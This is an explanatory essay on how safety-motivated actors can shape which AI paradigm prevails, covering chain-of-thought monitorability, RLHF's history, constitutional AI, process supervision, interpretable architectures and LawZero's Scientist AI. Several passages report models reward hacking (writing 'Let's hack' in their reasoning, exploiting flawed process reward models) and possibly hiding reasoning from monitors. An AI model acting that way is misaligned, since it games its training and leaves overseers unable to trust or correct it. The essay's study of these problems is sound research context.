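# How safety-motivated actors can influence which AI paradigm prevails

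## Paradigms, levers and how to judge their effect

An AI paradigm is the combination of architecture, training method and form of reasoning that developers use to build the leading AI systems of a period. Paradigms differ in cost and performance, and they may also differ in alignability, which is how easily the people in charge can make a system do what they intend and check that it does. If they do, people who worry about severe harm from AI have a reason to try to influence which paradigm prevails.

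A safety-motivated actor is any person or organization that acts partly to reduce the risk of such harm. It could be a graduate student, a charitable foundation, a government ministry, or a company that also wants to make money from the technology. A lever is a decision such an actor can make that could change which paradigm others adopt. Examples include funding a line of research, publishing a method, keeping it secret, choosing an architecture for a flagship product, and passing a law.

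The word "paradigm" comes from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who used it for the theories, tools and assumptions that a science shares for a time. When engineers change paradigm, they also change what they study, because they build different machines. Whoever influences the choice of paradigm in AI therefore influences which systems people will have to oversee.

### The present paradigm

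*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) notes that nearly all frontier systems, meaning the most capable at the time, use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list once, partly by drawing on the lists of other tokens through a mechanism called attention, which gives more weight to the tokens most relevant to the one being updated. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again.

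In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Designers don't set the parameters by hand or plan which features the layers will detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of image models, where early layers may come to detect edges and deeper ones faces.

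Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces complete attempts at a task, a scoring procedure assigns each a reward, and the algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers now use automatic checks heavily to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in text (a chain of thought) before they answer or act.

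That last step is recent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier capability gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, but since the beginning of 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Korbak and colleagues describe a "previous paradigm", in which nearly all the pressure on a model came from data that humans had written or rated, and contrast it with the reasoning-model paradigm, which relies on rewards for correct outcomes. The transformer stayed in place throughout, so a paradigm can change without a change of architecture.

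Developers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining a transformer takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so pretraining a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 FLOP. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays an estimate that the largest training runs probably passed that figure in 2025. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which already limits who can try a new design at full size.

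### Where a choice can be made

Someone who wants a different kind of AI can intervene at three levels. The base architecture determines which calculations a network performs and in what order. Alternatives to the ordinary transformer include networks that carry a running memory from token to token, and designs with recurrent depth, which run some layers several times before producing the next token. The training objective determines what counts as success, such as predicting text, pleasing a human rater, getting the right answer, or some mixture of these. The third level is the form of reasoning. Intermediate steps can happen in written text or in the network's internal numbers, and the latter is called latent reasoning, or often "neuralese".

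Some of these levels are easier to change than others. A new base architecture usually means paying for pretraining again, while a laboratory can apply a new training objective to a model it already has. The form of reasoning depends on both the architecture and the training objective, so a rule that fixed only the architecture could leave the form of reasoning unconstrained.

The same case shows why alignability might differ between designs. Within a transformer, numbers flow only upward through the layers. A result from a high layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back in. In a 100-layer network, a chain of dependent steps can therefore run through at most 100 layers without going through a written token, however long the input is. With 1,000 tokens of working-out, the chain can reach about 100,000 layers. So a model doing a task that needs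 long serial reasoning has to put some of that reasoning into text, where an overseer can read it. Korbak and colleagues point out that models caught exploiting a flaw in their training have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. A model that passes its internal numbers directly from one step to the next has no such bottleneck and might not need to write anything down.

Written reasoning does make a model easier to monitor, but only under certain conditions. The text can omit the incriminating part, a model could come to use words in a private sense, and some harmful acts take little reasoning. Training can also make the text less reliable without any change to the architecture, for instance if developers reward reasoning for looking inoffensive. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose measuring legibility,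 which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The several frontier models they tested scored high on both. However, the method measures what models do by default, and they say it is no substitute for tests on a model that is trying to evade its monitor.

### Differential technological development

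The idea of favouring one technology over another for safety's sake is older than the present paradigm. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argues that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent. Bans get broken, and for a few technologies a single violation would be fatal. Bostrom argued that people can still influence how fast technologies develop and potentially the order in which they arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. His main example was molecular nanotechnology, for which he wanted defensive systems in place before many independent powers had offensive ones.

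Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. A technology's commercial potential can also change. Opposition to nuclear power plausibly stopped or delayed some reactor types by making them too expensive to pursue, without an outright ban.

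Nielsen's more troubling objection is that people cannot agree on which technologies belong on which side. A missile shield helps a country defend itself but may also make it readier to strike first. Bostrom's own paper listed superintelligence among the technologies to accelerate, because it would help with the other risks, but Nielsen suspects that few people today would class it that way. Written reasoning has some of the same ambiguity, because it lets overseers read part of what a model is doing but also makes the model more capable.

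Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, is somewhat more hopeful about foresight. He grants that it often fails (Soviet censors let a researcher publish the theory that American engineers later used for stealth aircraft) but thinks it works better where the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology. Latent reasoning is arguably such a case, since it is defined by its lack of text, but a vague promise that some new architecture will be "safer" is not.

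The order in which technologies arrive matters even if everything feasible eventually gets built. According to Sandberg, the first to arrive gets a head start in investment, sets standards, attracts users and shapes the regulations that apply to later ones. Similarly, the first AI design that works at scale gains engineers who know its quirks, software tuned to it and safety tools built for it. A more alignable design that arrives three years later has to displace an incumbent that has had three years of refinement. It also matters a great deal which design developers are using when systems first become able to do severe harm, and whether overseers have had time to prepare for the others.

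Solar power is an encouraging precedent. Governments and companies persisted with it while it was uncompetitive. According to Sandberg, the price of a panel falls by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total volume shipped, so ten doublings would reduce it to about 11 per cent of its starting level (0.8^10). Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, also take low-emission energy as their model and propose advancing low-risk substitutes ahead of risky technologies in fields such as AI. The analogy is loose because solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, whereas a safer AI design may perform worse and has to catch up with a rival that is improving fast.

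Promoting a design also requires less agreement than preventing one. Sandberg observes that one willing funder is enough to start a beneficial project even if all the others misjudge it, while keeping a harmful technology out of use requires restraint from everyone capable of building it. This favours levers that create alternatives, although starting a design is far from enough to make it prevail.

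### Direction and pace

An intervention can change the direction of AI, meaning what kind of system reaches a given level of capability, or its pace, meaning when a system of any kind reaches that level. A grant for an architecture that people can inspect is meant to change the direction. A pause on all large training runs changes the pace, but it leaves the direction unchanged if everyone resumes with the same methods.

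In practice, changing the direction of AI development overlaps with changing its pace. Differential development depends on relative pace, since slowing one design enough compared with another changes the direction. Efforts to change one can also affect the other. A method that makes systems easier to steer makes them more useful, and so may attract investment and speed up the whole field. A limit on chips, meant to slow a rival, gives that rival's engineers a reason to look for designs that need less computation, which may be easier or harder to oversee than the ones they replace.

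### The commercial forces

Any lever works against, or along with, a great deal of money. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to the tally of their guidance in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). A $10 million safety grant equals about seven minutes of that spending, though not all of it goes to AI.

Most of this money is not tied to any one position on alignability, since the same data centre can train a readable model or an opaque one. The spending rewards whichever design gives the most capability per dollar, and the pressure for returns is rising. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that heavy AI spending pushed Amazon's free cash flow below zero for a second consecutive quarter. A company in that position will find it hard to keep paying for a safer design that costs noticeably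 more. If the safer design is cheaper, the same pressure will spread it, and a lever may not be needed.

Customers do demand some safety. Nielsen argues that markets supply it well when the buyer bears an obvious and immediate risk, as with early jet airliners, whose manufacturers learned quickly from the de Havilland Comet crashes. They supply it poorly when the harm is delayed, is hard to measure or falls on third parties. This suggests that companies will work on the part of alignability that users notice, such as whether an assistant follows instructions, and neglect the part that matters only in a rare disaster.

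### Reach, counterfactual effect and durability

With forces that large at work, people can easily mistake activity for influence. Three tests help tell them apart. The first is reach, the share of frontier development that a lever affected. A method used by fifty university groups but no leading developer has almost no reach, however often it is cited.

A lever's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so the evidence is always indirect: whether other groups were close to the same idea, whether a company had commercial reasons to do the same thing, and when the relevant events happened. Sometimes a lever only makes something happen a year sooner, which can still be important if the order of arrival matters.

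A change is durable if it lasts after it starts to reduce performance or cost money. The durability of a commitment is untested until keeping it has done one or the other.

Suppose five companies do all frontier training, with 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the computation. A foundation funds and publishes a training method that keeps written reasoning readable. The companies with 25 and 15 per cent adopt it, so it reaches 40 per cent of frontier training. But the larger of the two had an almost identical method ready for the same release, so 25 per cent would have had readable reasoning anyway. The foundation's counterfactual effect is therefore only 15 percentage points. Two years later, engineers find that dropping the method cuts the cost of running a model by a fifth. The smaller company drops it and the larger one does not. Anyone who only counted users would credit the foundation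 with the remaining 25 per cent, although the foundation no longer has any effect. Its contribution was two years of readable reasoning at the smaller company, and the value of that depends on what the company's systems could do in those two years.

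## Research agendas that became standard training methods

RLHF, which trains models on people's preferences, started as a project of safety researchers, and six years later most leading developers were using it. It progressed from a small-scale result to a demonstration on a large language model, then to a hugely popular product, and then competitors imitated it. It is the best-documented case of a safety agenda changing the training objective of frontier models.

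### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A robot trained on a formula that roughly captures the task will often score well without doing what its designer wanted. They connected this to wider worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from those of their makers, and proposed learning the reward from human judgements.

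Their method uses two neural networks. One, the policy, chooses actions. The other, the reward model, predicts how much people would like the resulting behaviour. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
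3. The software adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices people have made so far.

If R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the model predicts for clips A and B, its predicted probability that a person will choose A is

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If A is ahead by 2 points, the model gives an 88 per cent probability that the person picks A. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice, so it is largest for confident mistakes. In this example, the loss is about 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if the person picks B.

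With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks without access to the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. They estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computation.

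Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier work on the basic idea. Their contribution was to reduce the human feedback it required enough to make it practical for deep neural networks. They also found a weakness that still matters. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the policy could reach situations that the reward model had not been trained to evaluate. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped prevent this.

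### From Atari to ChatGPT

OpenAI researchers next applied the method to continuing text in a chosen style (2019) and to summarizing text (2020). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it on GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that could continue almost any text but often failed to do what its user wanted. This was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, which called the resulting models InstructGPT.

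The team hired about 40 contractors. It first trained GPT-3 to imitate written demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked answers from best to worst, usually four to nine per prompt. The team then trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the pairs of answers in each ranking (36 pairs for a ranking of nine), using a Bradley-Terry loss. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model on 31,000 prompts so that its answers would score higher on the reward model.

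Most of the ranked answers came from the imitation-trained model, so the reward model was less trustworthy on text unlike that. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with this by penalizing drift from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the training algorithm tried to increase the average of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability of the answer under the current model, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a flattering stock reply earns an undeserved score of 3, while a sensible answer earns 2. If the current model is 1,000 times likelier than the starting model to give the stock reply, and β is 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × ln 1,000, or about 1.4. That reduces the stock reply's score to 1.6, below the 2 for a sensible answer whose probability hasn't changed.

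In 85 per cent of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. They even preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The main training run took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

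The safety gains were narrower. The models produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but more when prompted to be toxic. They showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. During training the team put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, and the models improved most in the part of alignability that customers notice.

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way on dialogues. By one estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* (2023) lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard among the models trained with RLHF. Engineers have since changed the 2017 procedure, but they still train models on human preferences. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several variants, such as direct preference optimization, that do this without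 a separate reward model.

### The dispute over what RLHF changed

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended RLHF research by arguing that researchers learn more about a safety problem by building the obvious solution and seeing where it breaks than by arguing in advance that it will. Its techniques also carry over to more ambitious schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. On the risk of speeding up dangerous capabilities, he thought that RLHF had so far added little commercial value, since companies could get most of the benefit by training on good examples. He also thought they would have developed RLHF themselves once it was worth real money.

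One critic commenting on Christiano's essay thought this badly understated the effect. The critic credited ChatGPT with the equivalent of roughly $10 billion in extra investment in AI capabilities, and RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. The critic also doubted that companies would inevitably have developed RLHF, because no capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own version except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue agent trained with human feedback and described two months before ChatGPT came out, is one partial counterexample. But Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's senior authors, had previously worked on RLHF at OpenAI, so Sparrow is weak evidence of independent invention.

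Christiano replied that ChatGPT owed its success more to its free chat interface and a better underlying model. He guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed very powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated the acceleration at eight to sixteen weeks.

Commenters compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, as a natural experiment. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on the second but not the first, and Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest. However, the two models may also have differed in their data. Even without that difference, the comparison would only show the effect of reinforcement learning, because the first model had also learned from outputs that human reviewers rated highly. Human feedback as a whole could have helped much more. Others pointed to Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as an example of what happens without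 RLHF, but they were guessing about how Microsoft had trained it, and poor training data could equally explain its behaviour.

Another objection was that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference. Christiano answered that in most of science and engineering, anyone's work mainly makes something happen sooner. This seems right, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. Someone who argues that the early work did little to speed up products because RLHF was inevitable cannot also credit that work with RLHF's full value for safety research. The defence has to be that RLHF's early years were worth more to safety researchers than to product teams. That is plausible for 2017 to 2021, when few people used the method commercially, but much less clear for the year around ChatGPT's release.

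Some form of preference training would very probably have arrived anyway, because the idea had many precursors and companies had a strong incentive to make chatbots obedient. Safety researchers seem to have made it arrive sooner, perhaps by a year or more, and to have settled many of its details. How much that accelerated AI as a whole is still guesswork.

### Replacing human feedback with AI feedback

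Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, later moved to Anthropic, where researchers soon altered the method. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human judgements of helpfulness but had a model judge harm. The "constitution" is a list of written principles, 16 for each stage of training.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to elicit something harmful. Software then prompts the model to criticize its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite it. Bai and colleagues did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had written the rest. They then trained a fresh model on the revised answers.

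The second stage resembles RLHF. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model uses a principle to choose between them. If it assigns 70 per cent probability to the first answer, the training label is 0.7. A preference model is trained on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and it supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human harm labels. It also explained its refusals, whereas the earlier models had often just declined to engage. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer explanations to evasions, while the older human labels had rewarded evasive answers. Too much training produced other faults, such as preachy answers that ended by assuring users they were valued.

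One attraction for oversight is that people can read a constitution's principles, while nobody can look through tens of thousands of separate labels and work out what they add up to. However, using more principles did not noticeably improve harmlessness scores, and the model's critiques were often inaccurate even when its revisions were good. Outsiders can learn from a published constitution what the developer was aiming for, but they still have to test whether the model follows it.

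Other laboratories have taken up at least parts of this approach. The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, that it used constitutional AI for questions without a checkable answer, with the model's own votes as feedback. In 2024 OpenAI introduced "deliberative alignment", in which a model grades answers against written safety policies. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI took that from Anthropic, because using a model to do expensive labelling is a fairly obvious way to save money, and the companies don't publish their full training recipes. The spread of AI feedback is therefore clearer than how much of it would have happened without Anthropic's paper.

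### Rewarding the reasoning or the result

Process supervision scores each step of a model's reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards a solution whenever the final answer is right, even if the reasoning was wrong and the answer lucky. Safety researchers liked process supervision because, if it works, it rewards a model for reasoning in ways that people endorse.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tested process supervision on competition mathematics. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the probability that each step was correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities, so a solution with ten steps at 95 per cent each scored about 60 per cent.

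The researchers then generated many solutions to each test problem and used a reward model to select one. The model trained with process supervision selected a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 problems, more than a model trained on outcomes. On newer science and mathematics exams, the process-supervised model scored 72.9 per cent and the outcome-supervised model 63.8 per cent. Because the two models had learned from different data, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of model learned from identical solutions. Process supervision produced better results at every quantity of data tested.

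This looked like a safer method that also performed better, although the researchers had used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A reward model can rank ordinary solutions well and still have errors that another model would learn to exploit over thousands of rounds of training.

DeepSeek ran into this problem when it developed R1, the reasoning model it released openly in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for abandoning process rewards: a "step" is hard to define in general reasoning, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and training against a learned judge leads to reward hacking, where the model raises its score without doing the task better. Constantly retraining the judge would have taken more resources and complicated the training process. DeepSeek did find process reward models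 useful for ranking finished answers, which is the use OpenAI had tested.

Other researchers' work supports these complaints. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes human step labels as costly, slow and hard to scale, particularly where labelling takes expertise. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing process reward models usually generalize poorly to problems harder than those in the standard datasets. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on process reward models' scores can exploit systematic flaws in those scores.

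For R1's main reasoning stage, DeepSeek instead used simple rules that checked the final answer, the format and whether the model kept to one language. It included the language rule because an earlier version had mixed languages and produced reasoning that was hard to read. DeepSeek then added a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, so preference training remained in use alongside the newer method.

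Outcome rewards still dominate published work on reasoning models. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning uses them alone, and *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) attributes their popularity to low cost and reliability. It is less certain what the leading closed laboratories do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) relays a belief that OpenAI also uses process rewards, but OpenAI has not disclosed its training method, and the belief is inferred from the company's older research and its description of an early reasoning model.

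Even developers who score individual steps may not be doing what the safety researchers had in mind. A popular way to avoid human labelling is to take a partial solution, have a model finish it several times and count how often the final answer is right. If seven of ten attempts succeed, the step scores 0.7. This is affordable and gives more detailed feedback than a single final score, but it rewards a step for leading to the right answer, whether or not a person would accept the reasoning. Process supervision of this kind could therefore lose most of its supposed advantage for alignment.

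### Why some methods spread

Usefulness explains much of the difference. Human raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to one 100 times its size, and AI feedback reduced labelling work while making assistants less evasive. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that developers might reject a technique with a high "alignment tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safer behaviour. Their own method lowered performance on some standard language tests, but they recovered most of the loss by mixing some next-token prediction back into training.

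Yet process supervision also made models more useful, at least in OpenAI's experiments. In mathematics and programming, however, it had to compete with software that can check a final answer or run a test at almost no cost. These checks are much harder to exploit than a model trained to grade answers. RLHF had no competitor this strong for open-ended requests. The main alternative was to train on public collections of language tasks with instructions attached. Contractors preferred InstructGPT 78 per cent of the time over a model trained on one such collection and 79 per cent of the time over a model trained on another. A safer method has to beat the best cheap alternative in its own domain, which is harder than improving on an untrained model.

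A method is also more likely to become standard if engineers can adopt it without rebuilding the rest of their training process. Constitutional AI changed the source of the harm labels and left the rest of the RLHF procedure almost unchanged. Process supervision, by contrast, needs a definition of a step, a new kind of data and a judge that stays accurate as the model changes.

Some methods are also proposed before models are good enough to use them. Christiano said he had underestimated, by a factor of about 100, how large models would need to be before debate and related techniques started giving interesting results. Lack of adoption in one generation of models is therefore only moderate evidence against an agenda. Lightman and colleagues expected that final answers in more complex domains would often be hard to check. Outcome rewards would then lose much of their cost advantage in those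 domains, and judging the steps might become worth the effort.

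## Architecture choices at safety-focused labs

RLHF and AI feedback changed how developers train transformers, but not the architecture itself. A safety-focused lab could also choose an architecture because it is easier to understand or control. No lab founded to focus on safety appears to have said publicly that it did this for its main models.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell which architectures these labs have chosen. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, doesn't publish the architecture of its Claude models. The clearest evidence dates from before Claude's release. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic research models with up to 50 billion parameters, which were conventional transformers similar in design to GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher. Claude is presumably also a fairly conventional transformer,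 but this is an inference from those models and from what the rest of the industry does. OpenAI, which also began with a safety mission, is similarly secretive. Its use of recurrent depth allows more computation between written tokens, so it is not a good example of a lab choosing readability.

Both companies have, however, published experiments in which they redesigned a transformer to make it easier to read.

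### Softmax linear units

Each layer of a transformer contains an attention mechanism and a multilayer perceptron, which is made of units called neurons. For every token, each neuron produces a number, its activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws, so researchers can't work out what a layer is doing just by seeing which neurons are active. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons and therefore stores many of them as overlapping patterns across several neurons.

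Elhage and colleagues tried to discourage this by changing the activation function, which turns a neuron's input into its output. The usual function treats each neuron separately. Theirs, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), makes the neurons in a layer compete. If xᵢ is the input to neuron i, its output is

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer. Consider two inputs to a layer of four neurons, (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Both have the same overall size (the square root of the sum of squares is 2). The function turns the first into about (1.4, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 71 per cent of its size. It turns the second into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which keeps 25 per cent. A network trained with SoLU therefore has a reason to concentrate each feature in one neuron.

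On its own, the change made SoLU models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a normalization step, which rescales the layer's output to a standard size. With this step, SoLU models performed like ordinary models within about 5 per cent of their size, and training slowed by less than 1 per cent.

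To measure readability, the researchers looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron and spent a minute or two judging whether a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. They did this for 60 neurons from each model without knowing which design a neuron came from. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share that passed rose from about 35 to 60 per cent. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent, a difference of about five neurons in 60, which could easily be chance.

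The normalization step may also have undone part of the benefit. It amplifies the faint, spread-out patterns that SoLU had suppressed, so the network can still use them. Someone who looked only at the activations before this step could miss those features and think they had understood the whole layer. One researcher's informal check of a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right" also suggested this. The researchers later became more pessimistic about their readability test too, because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and many when weakly active.

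Elhage and colleagues don't report using SoLU in a product, and its fading benefit at 50 billion parameters would have been a good reason not to use it. By 2025, Anthropic researchers were tracing circuits in the company's production models with tools that they fitted after training, which also suggests that they weren't relying on neurons designed to be readable. But a company could use both approaches, so it remains unknown whether any version of Claude has used SoLU.

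### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more drastic change. A transformer's weights set the strength of the connections between its parts. In an ordinary, "dense" model, nearly all weights are nonzero, so each neuron has many connections. The researchers forced most weights to zero by keeping only the largest ones in each weight matrix after each training step, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

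The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest components that could still do the task with all other components fixed at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

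The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention mechanism carries that information to the point where the model has to close the quotation. The researchers also confirmed that deleting only the circuits they found severely damaged performance.

The researchers could also use a circuit to predict mistakes. One model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and it estimated nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They realized that a very long list would dilute the average. Long lists did cause errors, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label on a neuron, because the test could have shown the explanation was wrong. *Individual Parameters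 in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work to single weights and reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the surviving ones, far more than in dense models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. They call such models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". Better software could remove some of the waste, but they doubt that sparse networks will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

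OpenAI's researchers propose using sparse models to study ordinary dense ones, rather than to replace them in production. To test one way of doing this, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second example worked less well. The researchers suggest building sparse counterparts for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining a whole frontier model. If that succeeded, sparse models would help overseers despite being too expensive for production, but they would do so by making the dominant design more acceptable.

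### What a less efficient design costs

Suppose a laboratory spends $400 million a year on training models and $1.2 billion on running them, and has $2 billion in revenue. That leaves $400 million for everything else. If a safer design needs 25 per cent more computation for the same capability, the computing bill rises from $1.6 billion to $2 billion, using up all the revenue. If the design needs 100 times as much computation, the bill is $160 billion.

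The laboratory could instead keep its spending constant and accept a weaker model. If its competitors quadruple their training compute every year, a design that needs k times as much compute puts it log(k)/log(4) years behind. That is about two months for a 25 per cent penalty and 3.3 years for a 100-fold one. A SoLU model without the normalization step performs like a model 30 to 50 per cent smaller, so it would have to be 1.4 to 2 times as large to compensate. Training it on the same amount of text would then take 1.4 to 2 times the compute, a delay of three to six months.

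A laboratory with a comfortable lead could accept a two-month delay. A six-month delay would be a hard decision, and no company could stay at the frontier with a delay of more than three years. Elhage and colleagues thought that even a dramatic gain in interpretability would be "a tough sell" if it meant spending millions of dollars more for equivalent performance. They therefore worked hard to remove SoLU's performance penalty, even though doing so probably let some of the unreadable features back in.

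### Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, exists to develop a different design for AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out the original idea. An agent has intelligence, goals, and means of acting on the world. Bengio and his co-authors want to build a "Scientist AI" that has the intelligence to make predictions but no goals or means of acting.

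The core of Scientist AI, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05. An ordinary language model gives probabilities for the next token, and these depend on what people tend to write as well as on what is true.

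LawZero wants to prevent the Predictor from learning to imitate people. The first step is to rewrite the training data to distinguish "X is true" from "someone claimed X". If 100 websites repeat a rumour, the data contain 100 records of someone repeating it. The rumour may be true, or the websites may have copied one another, and the Predictor has to weigh these explanations against the rest of the data. A written threat or a plea not to be shut down would likewise enter the data as something a person wrote, which the Predictor has to explain rather than continue.

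The second requirement is "consequence-invariance", which means that nothing in training may depend on what the Predictor's answers cause. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict a World Cup result correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. If developers reward a system when its predictions come true, it could likewise learn to make them come true. The Predictor therefore learns only from a fixed dataset, and developers may not even choose between versions based on how well their answers turned out after release.

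Ordinary computer code, which people can inspect, makes any decisions. Before releasing an answer, the code uses the Predictor to estimate the chance of harm with and without the release. For example, if a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, the Predictor might estimate a 30 per cent chance of harm if the user gets the answer and 5 per cent otherwise. Releasing the answer would then raise the odds of harm from about 0.05 to 0.43, roughly eightfold. If the designers allow the odds to double at most, the code withholds the answer.

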